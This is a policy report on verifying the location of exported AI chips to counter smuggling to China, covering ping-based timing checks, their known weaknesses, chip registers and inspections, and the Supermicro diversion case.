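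Network detours make the problem worse. Internet companies route traffic according to their commercial agreements and spare capacity, so data often travels much farther than the straight-line distance. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, that travelled 11,050 km by way of St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. A detour can only make a chip look farther away than it is, which makes it harder to confirm that a compliant operator's chip is where it should be. This mainly affects operators with poor connections.

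Time the chip spends preparing its reply also increases the calculated maximum distance, by 150 km per millisecond if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The server can safely subtract only the time that the chip is certain to need. If it subtracted 2 ms for a signature that took 1 ms, the calculated limit would be 150 km too short, and the chip could be outside it.

Measuring how the local internet behaves can tighten the estimate. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) has landmarks ping one another to collect many pairs of known distances and measured delays. In the version the design document adopts, the system then draws a curve above about 95% of the observed distances and uses it to convert each new delay into a likely maximum distance. Landmark operators have to repeat this process as routes change.

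This produces smaller circles than the speed of light in a vacuum does, but they are less certain to contain the chip. The curve is drawn so that about one in twenty of the measurements behind it came from a machine further away than it predicts. Because it is based on ordinary traffic, it also cannot allow for an operator who has paid for an unusually direct line. A regulator could reasonably use the calibrated estimate to decide which chips to look at, and the vacuum bound when it needs to be certain that a chip is not in China.

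### What several landmarks can achieve

Each landmark gives a circle that contains the chip, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. With many landmarks in different directions, the overlap can become quite small. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, in which a program searches for the position that best fits all the measured delays.

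Alpay and Alpay tested the network part of this on rented AI chips, using measurement devices that volunteers and companies host at published locations. For a machine in Sofia, they at first had usable times from only 30 devices, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York, Mumbai and seven other distant cities, but not Reykjavik. They then timed a Blackwell B200 from 169 devices around the world. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, which limits the distance to 79 km at fibre speed, or about 119 km at vacuum speed. Combining the measurements put the chip within 44 km of the data centre its provider named. For an older V100, measurements from 167 devices narrowed the distance only to 270 km, because the nearest device was further away.

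The last two tests used almost the same number of devices, so the difference came from how close the nearest one was. One of the 169 devices in the B200 test had to be left out because it reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered position. Its owner had most likely registered it in the wrong place, and a landmark can't be used to locate a chip unless its own position is reliably known.

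These tests timed the connection to the server holding the chip, and the chip did not sign the timed replies. They are good evidence of how precise the timing can be under favourable conditions, but they did not cover the complete exchange.

Other published accuracy figures are broadly similar. The design document reports location estimates to within about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and comparable precision in the United States with 450. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a paper in favour of the bill, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) and calls this enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, puts it at about 50 miles (80 km) in its own paper, also titled *The Chip Security Act*. Both papers may rely on the same academic experiments, which took place in Europe and the United States, where networks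 are dense. Without local tests, it is unclear whether the results would hold in Thailand or Indonesia.

How precise a measurement must be to rule out China also depends on the landmark's location. Singapore is about 2,000 km from even Hainan, China's southern island province, but Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. Assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 0.9 ms to rule out China. The B200 in Alpay and Alpay's test would have met that standard, and the V100 would have missed it by a wide margin.

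### How many landmarks

Estimates of the number of landmarks needed range from a few dozen to several hundred, mainly because they are for different tasks. Brass and Aarne want only to show that a chip is outside restricted countries, and think "several dozen" landmarks would be enough for the whole world. They consider a place covered if the nearest restricted territory is further away than the maximum distance a landmark can establish for chips there. A few landmarks would therefore be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, they expect to need one for each large city or small region.

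AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, which is a more demanding goal. Either number is small compared with the networks that cloud companies already run, and a verifier could rent servers from those companies. However, the design document advises against using data centres that send traffic over a cloud company's private network before it reaches the public internet, since this can add delay and make every nearby chip look further away.

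### Working versions

A team of data centre security experts has demonstrated ping-based location checks on an H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the team used only off-the-shelf software, and its members said "a small team of generalist software engineers" built the prototype in a few weeks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype a "rudimentary version" of the approach.

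The demonstration resolves one of the industry's doubts by showing that an H100 can take part in the exchange without new hardware. It is weaker evidence on precision, because the 60-mile figure that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes is for the method in general. The foundation also argues that Nvidia could add the function to chips it has already exported by updating their firmware. That seems right for chips whose owners cooperate, but a smuggler would have no reason to install the update.

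Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works on the same principle. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes an early version that used the chips' confidential computing features and timed their communication with servers that Nvidia runs. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that this version is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Nvidia therefore chose timing over GPS in a product for its own customers before any law required it to choose a method.

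All of these versions work only when the chip is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to a challenge, so if a smuggler diverts it on the way to its first data centre, there is no change of location to detect. The only sign would be that the chip had never reported, and someone would notice that only if they were expecting a report. Some lawful data centres also keep their machines off outside networks for security. The CAIS Action Fund concedes that these would need another kind of check, such as an audit.

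### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, is the most systematic comparison of methods so far. The Georgetown research centre CSET published it in September 2026. It judges each method on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The cases described above show why a regulator would want all four. GPS is very accurate, but its user can fake the result. The inspection in the Malaysian case failed on repeatability.

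Feldgoise explained the results in Tavenner's (2026) interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods that month for effectiveness and for how much access they require.

| Method | Meets all four criteria, according to CSET | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Access needed, according to the same paper |
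|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location verification | Yes | High | Not invasive |
| Physical inspection | Yes | High | Invasive |
| Mail-in inspection | No | High | Relatively invasive |
| Video inspection | No | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated | Not rated |
| GPS | No | Not rated | Not rated |
| Location from nearby networks | No | Not rated | Not rated |

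The two papers disagree most clearly about mail-in inspections, in which the owner has to send a chosen chip to an inspector at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald call these random return requests and rate them highly, because an owner in Malaysia could not easily produce a chip within a day or two if it was really in Shenzhen. But they warn that the owner might send a different chip with a copied serial number, a weakness that would count against the method on security. The two papers agree on ping-based checks and physical inspections.

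CSET prefers ping-based checks to other methods, but it also reports "significant shortcomings" in location verification and says they have received too little attention. It recommends that BIS at first let companies choose their own method so that industry can test the options. Feldgoise would limit that choice to methods that meet all four criteria. The Chip Security Act's June text is more permissive because it would also accept company declarations.

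The two papers also differ on who should run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chip manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD, which already control the firmware and the device keys. CSET prefers an independent operator certified by BIS, because a manufacturer that timed its customers' chips would have a conflict of interest.

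## How the timing check can be evaded

A smuggler can defeat a ping-based check by stopping the chip's replies or by making them misleading. Stopping them takes no skill, but making them misleading is harder, and only smugglers who need the authorities to keep believing a false location have much reason to try.

A chip's owner can easily disable the location pings, but routing them through a proxy, which passes messages on from somewhere else, is much less useful to a smuggler. The reply must carry the chip's signature, so the challenge still has to travel to the chip and back. The extra stop delays the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is. Critics sometimes treat the two methods as equally easy. Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, writes in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that pings can be "routed through proxy networks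 or disabled with relative ease".

### Silence

An owner can keep a chip off outside networks at almost no cost, and this works as well for ten thousand chips as for one. The chip never responds to the timing check, so the check produces no location that an investigator could find suspicious.

A smuggled chip can evade the timing check without faking a reply if it can pass for one that is merely offline. A fast signed reply is strong evidence that a chip is near a landmark, because only that chip should be able to produce the signature and no signal travels faster than light. But a missing reply is only weak evidence of smuggling, because some lawful data centres isolate their machines for security, and chips also stop replying when they break down, lose their connection or change hands.

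Much of the dispute over location checks comes from the difference between what a reply and a failure to reply can establish. Supporters tend to focus on replies. CNAS (2025), for example, recommended a feature that would let an owner "prove that the chip is not located in the PRC". Critics tend to point to the chips that will never reply. Both are right, and how much an investigator can learn from a chip's failure to reply depends largely on how long it continues.

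A chip's failure to respond to a check is weak evidence of smuggling at first, but the evidence gets stronger with time. Suppose smugglers have taken 5,000 of 100,000 exported chips to China and keep them all offline. If 5% of the 95,000 lawful chips miss a given check, 4,750 of them are silent too, so a silent chip is about as likely to be lawful as smuggled. If only 0.5% of the lawful chips (475) are still silent a month later, more than nine in ten silent chips are smuggled, but the smugglers have been able to use their chips for that month.

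A chip may stop responding to the timing check because it has broken down. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year, so breakdowns probably wouldn't explain 500 of them going silent in the same month. But a small reseller could divert one chip and claim it had broken down, and network data alone would not disprove the claim.

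The main countermeasure is to require owners to explain why a chip has not responded for a long time. The unsigned design document proposes that owners report events such as a chip's resale or retirement, and that a chip be flagged only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings. It also considers an attacker who floods the landmarks with traffic, which would keep lawful chips from responding and make smuggled ones harder to spot. Most such attacks last only hours, so repeated checks would usually outlast them.

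CSET recommends making a single body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and reporting it if it is elsewhere, even after several resales. Otherwise, each seller can assume that the next owner is keeping track.

Requiring chips to respond also changes how a missing response can be interpreted. While Fleet Intelligence was voluntary, a chip might have failed to respond simply because its operator had declined to install the tool. Once Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds is in force, a neocloud whose chips stop responding will have to explain why to Nvidia. An operator who says its data centre is lawfully cut off from the internet should expect an audit instead.

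### Between export and installation

The check cannot start until someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, and smuggling is easiest before then. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggling typically happens in transit along established trade routes. It also cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over three months, after brief stops in Southeast Asian ports. Chips diverted this way might never reach a data centre where they could send a first reply.

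A deadline for a chip's first reply to the timing check would help detect smuggling. If a register recorded that 800 chips were due to start work in Johor by 1 March, their failure to reply by then would give investigators a lead. But lawful shipments can also wait in customs or in an unfinished building, and any deadline generous enough to allow for this gives smugglers the same time. By the deadline, the chips could be running in China, and investigators would have to work backwards through the shipping records.

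The Malaysian broker described earlier moved the chips only after they had passed an inspection. Ping-based checks would have worked better here than in a case where the chips vanished in transit, because the chips could have sent genuine responses from Malaysia that stopped when they left. With weekly checks, Nvidia or BIS might have learned of the move within days, and would have known where the chips had last been running.

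### Added delay

An operator can also delay the chip's replies or send them by an indirect route. Each extra millisecond widens the circle around the landmark in which the chip could be, which makes its location less certain but cannot make a distant chip look near.

A vague location estimate helps a smuggler only if the verifier accepts any chip that could be where it is registered. Brass and Aarne give the example of a chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, but running in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. A short delay in the chip's replies would make the estimated area include both cities. The chip would pass a test of whether it could be in Gdansk, but fail one that required the measurements to rule out Russia. Export controls call for the stricter test, and Brass and Aarne propose enforcing it with a hard limit on reply times. The verifier would treat any chip that missed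 the limit as possibly in a restricted country.

Some location systems estimate a chip's most likely position as well as its maximum distance from each landmark. An attacker can mislead these estimates by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. Brass and Aarne cite experiments by Gill and colleagues from 2010, in which added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. The attacker has to know where the landmarks are and keep the false position consistent. Added delays cannot defeat a hard limit on distance, because they cannot make a reply arrive sooner. A regulator might still use the estimated position to decide which chips to investigate first, but it should not clear a chip on that evidence alone.

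Deliberate delay may also attract attention. AI Frontiers notes that heavily delayed replies would give a suspiciously large range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. Brass and Aarne are less confident, because a verifier would find it very hard to tell whether a vague result came from tampering or a bad connection. They are probably right about a single reading. Over several weeks, though, a verifier could compare the chip with others in the same city and ask the internet provider about the route, as the design document suggests. If a modern data centre took 300 ms to answer a landmark across town every day, its owner would need to explain the delay.

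### Fast network links

Some operators could instead shorten the delay by leasing dark fibre, which is optical cable reserved for their own use and may take a more direct route than ordinary internet traffic. Brass and Aarne put the cost of leasing a single strand at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. For the distance between Kaliningrad and Gdansk, that comes to between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The cost does not grow with the number of chips, so although it would be absurd for one server, it would be a minor expense for a data centre holding $120 million worth of H100s.

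Brass and Aarne found no published calculation of how much an operator could gain this way, because earlier researchers had mostly assumed that nobody would try it. Physics limits the gain, however. A private line can defeat an estimate calibrated on typical internet traffic, but it can't beat a limit calculated at fibre speed. Radio or laser links could in principle beat that limit, but switching between fibre and another medium takes time and might cancel the advantage.

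The weakness matters mostly near borders. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the nearest part of China, so a verifier there can be sure that a chip is not in China if its reply arrives within about 13 ms, because even a private line from China would take longer. Most lawful chips in the city should meet that limit easily.

Location is harder to verify in Gdansk, because a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.67 ms to rule out Kaliningrad, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Even the well-connected B200 that Alpay and Alpay tested took 0.79 ms to answer its nearest device. If lawful chips often failed the strict limit, the verifier would be tempted to use a looser estimate, which a private line can exploit. Brass and Aarne suggest putting more landmarks near such borders and asking network companies which route a reply took.

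### A compromised landmark

All of these limits assume that the landmark reports the time accurately. Someone who took control of the landmark could make it falsely report that a reply from Shenzhen had arrived in 2 ms, and the chip's signature would still be genuine.

Brass and Aarne cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated location by about 700 km. The danger for export controls may be greater than this suggests. One fast reply is enough to show that a chip is not in China, so if the verifier relies on a single landmark, one compromised server could clear every chip that reports to it. This is the only spoofing method discussed here that works for thousands of chips at once and does not depend on distance.

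The simplest defence is to require fast replies to at least two landmarks in the same area, preferably in buildings run by different companies. The design document also proposes running the timing software in secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor that can prove their software is unaltered, and combining measurements in a way that remains accurate when a minority of landmarks report false ones. Brass and Aarne warn that Chinese agents could get physical access to landmarks inside China. A network meant to locate any chip in the world would ideally have some landmarks there, but a system that only needs to show that chips are outside China can do without them.

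### A copied device key

If someone copies a chip's device key to another machine, that machine can sign replies as if it were the chip. The machine could stay near a landmark in Malaysia and answer every challenge quickly while the chip runs in China. More precise timing would not expose this, because the replies do come from Malaysia.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protection of the key the main security issue for location checks of this kind. They were considering treaties that governments might cheat on, and expected chips to need better protection against tampering. Existing location checks use Nvidia's confidential computing to identify the chip. According to Tee and Happel, who cite an Nvidia technical paper, the company did not design it to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip.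 Smugglers have that access, and attackers have extracted secrets from other hardware built to protect them.

Each chip has its own key, so someone who extracts a key can impersonate only that chip. To hide a cluster of 2,400 chips, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction 2,400 times. A software flaw that exposed keys without physical work on each chip would remove this protection, at least until the maker fixed it. Tamper-resistant enclosures could make extraction harder. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant mechanism in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips, although a smuggler would have no reason to submit chips for retrofitting.

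### Fingerprints instead of keys

In a paper for a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance, Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint of the chip itself, which an attacker cannot easily copy. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. Each chip's fingerprint would be recorded before its sale, and the chip would have to produce it again during each location check.

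A single fingerprint would identify a chip only once, because the owner could save it and send it again from any computer. Tee and Happel's program therefore produces a different fingerprint for each starting number, called a seed. The maker would run the program on every chip with many secret seeds and store the results. A landmark would later send one unused seed, compare the chip's answer with the stored one and measure how long the answer took.

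The fingerprint comes from a race. An AI chip has many processing units that work in parallel, and the program makes them compete to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it found there, which shows its place in the order. Small physical differences between chips affect who gets there first. The seed decides which part of each unit takes part and how long it waits, and the program repeats the race many times. To compare two fingerprints, *a* and *b*, Tee and Happel add up the differences between their corresponding numbers:

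distance = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

They tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, close relatives of the H100. Each chip ran it ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and the other two as tests, matching each test fingerprint to the nearest one on record. They then averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs.

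| Test | Correct chip identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match from two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Random guessing would have identified the right chip about 4% of the time, so the differences between chips are measurable. A further test on eight chips with 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

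The perfect score is weaker evidence at the scale of export controls. The confidence interval allows for an error rate of up to 1.5%, which would mean up to 1,500 mistakes in one round of checks on 100,000 chips. More chips would also mean more near matches, and Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip to stay accurate. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays stable through shipping, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. If it drifted, the check could mistake an honest owner's chip for a different one.

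The experiment's task was also easier than a regulator's. Every test fingerprint came from one of the 24 chips on record, and the program picked the closest match. A regulator has to decide whether an answer is genuine when it might come from an unknown chip or from software imitating the right one. Tee and Happel call imitation an unsolved problem and say that finding out how hard it is to imitate a chip would take several rounds of attempted attacks.

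The fingerprint program's running time may be the most serious obstacle to the timing check. The program takes about 2,900 ms, while a fibre round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes at least 26 ms. An operator who could make the program run 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide the whole round trip. Tee and Happel recognise that faster or irregular running times could conceal a move, but their experiment measured only identification. The landmark could time a separate signed ping instead, but then the chip could send its fingerprint from China while a machine in Malaysia used the copied key to answer the ping. To prevent this, the fingerprint program would have to be much faster or have a very predictable running time.

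Recording and storing the answers should be manageable. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds, and recording eight runs of each would take the maker about 100 minutes per chip. But the maker would have to keep the answers secret, since anyone who stole them could impersonate the chips. The method also could not identify chips that smugglers already have, because it needs a fingerprint recorded before the chip is diverted. It is promising but still experimental, and for now it cannot replace a well-protected key.

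### A reseller, a smuggling ring and a state

Brass and Aarne classify attackers by how much they are willing to spend and how much they mind being caught. A small reseller, an organised ring and a government differ greatly on both. The table gives a rough judgement of what each could do, based on the costs and skills described above.

| Weakness | Opportunistic reseller | Organised smuggling ring | State |
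|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Yes, for all its chips | Yes, for thousands | Yes, for thousands |
| Diversion before installation | Yes, usually a few chips | Yes, for thousands | Yes, through a ring |
| Added delay | Possible, but little gain over silence | Yes, for thousands | Yes, for thousands |
| Fast private link | Too expensive | Near borders, for thousands | Near borders, for thousands |
| Compromised landmark | No | Unlikely | Possible, for thousands |
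| Copied device key | No | Unlikely, and then for a few chips | Possible for a few chips, for thousands only with a cheap method |

A reseller with a few servers can evade the check simply by selling them on unopened and, if anyone asks, saying that they are in storage or broken. A location check would deter the reseller mainly if its supplier would stop selling to it after an unexplained loss. That could be a serious threat to a business that hopes to buy more chips next year.

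An organised smuggling ring has more money and may have less to lose. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling ranges from a handful of chips to shipments of 10,000. Large schemes often use a shell company in a third country, which disappears once the chips have gone. Such a company does not care if its chips stop responding, because it will no longer exist by the time BIS writes to it. The alert would still help investigators trace the distributor that supplied the company, and might stop a second order.

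A ring that wants to keep using the same company, by contrast, has to make its chips appear to be in the right place month after month. Brass and Aarne think covert smugglers would struggle to keep their false readings plausible all the time, and would struggle more if a register tied each chip to a declared site. A ring might then have to buy chips registered near where it secretly meant to use them, which would rule out many of the usual routes. Feldgoise told Tavenner that such added costs could deter some smuggling, but that no one can know exactly how much.

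A state could attempt everything in the table, and no published test shows that current chips or landmarks would withstand it. But a government that receives smuggled chips on its own territory can usually just keep them offline, as a smuggling ring can. It would need copied keys or compromised landmarks mainly to protect a front company it wanted to keep using. If chips needed a satisfactory location reply to keep running, however, chips kept offline would stop working, and the government would have a much stronger reason to develop ways to forge the replies.

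## Registers, declarations and inspections

A ping-based check might show that a chip is within 500 km of a server in Singapore. Whether that is a concern depends on where the chip is supposed to be, and after a few resales perhaps nobody knows.

### One server, three resales

Suppose an American company lawfully exports a server with eight H100s to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells it to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which sells it to a cloud company in Johor. A year later the cloud company sells it to a broker who promises to install it in Penang. Such a chain is not unusual. Avellar and Grunewald describe a trade in which a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, sell mainly to a scattered network of small resellers.

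| Sale | Who has papers for it | What BIS would normally have |
|---|---|---|
| Export to Singapore | Server company, distributor, carrier | An electronic export filing, and a licence application if the sale needed one |
| Resale to Kuala Lumpur | Distributor, reseller | Nothing, unless the resale needed its own licence |
| Resale to Johor | Reseller, cloud company | Nothing, unless the resale needed its own licence |
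| Resale to the broker | Cloud company, broker | Nothing, unless the resale needed its own licence |

BIS's record may therefore end at the first resale. Even the export filing shows only the quantity shipped, and the general record-keeping rules do not require owners to log what they have on site.

If a location check later shows the server near Penang, the broker may have kept its promise, or the server may be on its way to China. If the server stops replying, BIS's file leads to the Singapore distributor, which can truthfully say it sold the server long ago. An investigator could follow the invoices from there, but every seller after the first is a foreign company. Avellar and Grunewald think following them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

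### Who is liable after a resale

Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products, unless they had "knowledge" that the distributor meant to divert them. Under BIS's guidance, however, a seller has to ask questions if a sale raises "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business or a configuration unsuitable for the declared location. The seller also must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips, a practice BIS calls self-blinding.

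These duties mostly concern the exporter's own sale. The server company in the example has to take a suspicious order from Singapore seriously. If it saw nothing suspicious, the knowledge rule gives it little reason to track the machine to Johor.

The foreign resellers are liable too, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine them on its own authority, but an arrest requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and then an extradition. A fine does little to deter a shell company set up for one order, and its owners may live where the United States cannot easily reach them.

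### A register of chips

CSET's proposal to make one body responsible for every chip would close this gap. In the example, that body would expect the server to be first in Singapore, then in Kuala Lumpur, Johor and Penang. Nvidia could do this because it already knows which chips it made, but it would be policing its own customers. BIS has the legal authority but too few staff. Independent auditors would avoid both problems, but BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

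Whoever checks compliance needs a chip register that records each chip's identity, owner and authorised location. As a small precedent, BIS already requires data centres it has approved in advance as "validated end users" to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A wider register would be sensitive because it would show where customers keep their machines.

Register entries are still declarations, so the Penang broker could give a real address in Penang while shipping the server to Shenzhen. But a location check or a visit could then test that specific claim. Officials could also spot some lies without an inspection, for instance if two companies claimed the same serial number, or one company declared 300 servers at an address with room for 30. The system would probably work best if sellers stayed responsible for a chip until the buyer accepted it in the register, because they would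 then have a reason to record the sale.

The register would be incomplete at first. Avellar and Grunewald want it to include re-exports from third countries, but doubt that every reseller and foreign government would cooperate.

### Checking the declarations

**Shipping documents.** An auditor takes a random sample of chips and checks whether the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement agree on the parties, quantities and destinations. The auditor then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving records. BIS, an accredited auditor or the exporter's own compliance staff could do this, and language models could do much of the reading. The check is minimally intrusive because nobody enters a building. Avellar and Grunewald would apply it only to direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries, because following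 every chip through the resellers would be unworkable. In the example, it would therefore cover only the first sale.

People also forge documents. In the alleged scheme to buy servers through phony Thai customers, one defendant told another about a company with a convincing website and financial records. The other replied that he had faked his own weeks before, according to messages that Gerut cites. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Texas company that shipped H100s and H200s labelled as "adapter modules".

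**On-site inspections.** BIS or an accredited auditor would inspect data centres, with or without notice. Before a visit, the data centre would send the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of its racks and the names of the staff who will guide them. The inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers against BIS's records, photograph the equipment and write a report. A good record of what should be there helps, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can learn something without one. For example, a building too small for the expected number of chips is suspicious.

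Inspection is the most intrusive of the checks and takes the most staff time. Its known weakness is that an operator who expects inspectors can prepare by borrowing equipment or copying labels.

**Live video.** BIS or an accredited auditor can inspect a site by video. The data centre can install fixed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to monitor nuclear material. Each camera would be in view of another, so that any tampering would be filmed. Each would also hold a cryptographic certificate to prove which device the pictures came from. Or an employee can carry a camera around while the auditor gives instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras are intrusive mainly during installation, whereas a walkthrough takes up staff time at every inspection.

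An operator might replace the live feed with synthetic video, which AI can now generate convincingly in real time. Unpredictable instructions and an encrypted connection controlled by the auditor make this harder, but they do not help if the video is genuine and the servers in it are fake. Avellar and Grunewald also recall that the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. Similarly, cameras in a declared data centre can't show activity in an undeclared one.

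In a **random return request**, BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random from the register, and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there check the chips and send them back. Avellar and Grunewald, who draw on an October 2023 CNAS paper for this idea, suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia and keeping a reserve of chips for owners to use while theirs are being checked. Removing a chip occasionally should cause a data centre little disruption, since it already replaces failed ones, but embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

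Serial numbers could be copied, and the deadline also gives less protection than it seems to. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only a few hours, so a well-prepared smuggler could perhaps bring one chip back in time. A larger sample would be more likely to include a smuggled chip, and bringing back fifty chips at once would be much harder.

### What the ratings mean

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
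|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, only for setup |
| Video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on judgement, not experiments. They considered three kinds of adversary: well-funded organisations linked to a state, commercial buyers who use shell companies, and brokers who exist mainly to sell to forbidden customers. "High" means all three would find the check difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and "low" means one with moderate resources could do so alone.

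The high rating for on-site inspections is open to question, because the same paper describes a case in which smugglers allegedly prepared for one in great detail. In response, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff they meet, test whether the equipment works and look for tampered labels. The rating seems fair for an inspection that includes these checks, but too generous for one in which inspectors only read labels.

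### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men connected with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant. The details below are allegations and come mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

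According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang got executives of an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Meanwhile, the defendants and the company's executives gave Supermicro false records that listed the company as the end user.

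The Justice Department says the buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. It alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period its diversion figure covers. News reports often give the $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers rather than of all the purchases.

When Supermicro's compliance team wanted to inspect the servers, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas at the sites where the buyer claimed to be storing the real ones. Prosecutors have published photographs of some of the replicas in a rented warehouse, where they were on display for a Supermicro audit in August 2025.

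The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked them in Supermicro packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed the work. Sun also lied to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. The Justice Department describes all this as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the inspectors were deceived.

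Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

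On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly helped finance the purchases, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026). Supermicro replied that it no longer had any connection with the three men charged in March and had long since banned dealings with Megaspeed, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026).

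The new indictment is also relevant to estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions is based mostly on the Supermicro indictment and press reports about Megaspeed. If some of the same servers appear in both sources, the export-side total is too high, unless Epoch AI has already allowed for the overlap.

### Would a cryptographic check have exposed the replicas?

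A cryptographic check would have exposed the replicas, but an inspector would also have exposed them by plugging one in, because they did not work.

Attestation, the chip's signed proof of identity, is more useful against a better fake, such as a cheap working server with an expensive server's label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening the equipment by serial number, then confirming the result by getting a signature from powered-on chips. A forger who copied the label would still need the key to produce that signature.

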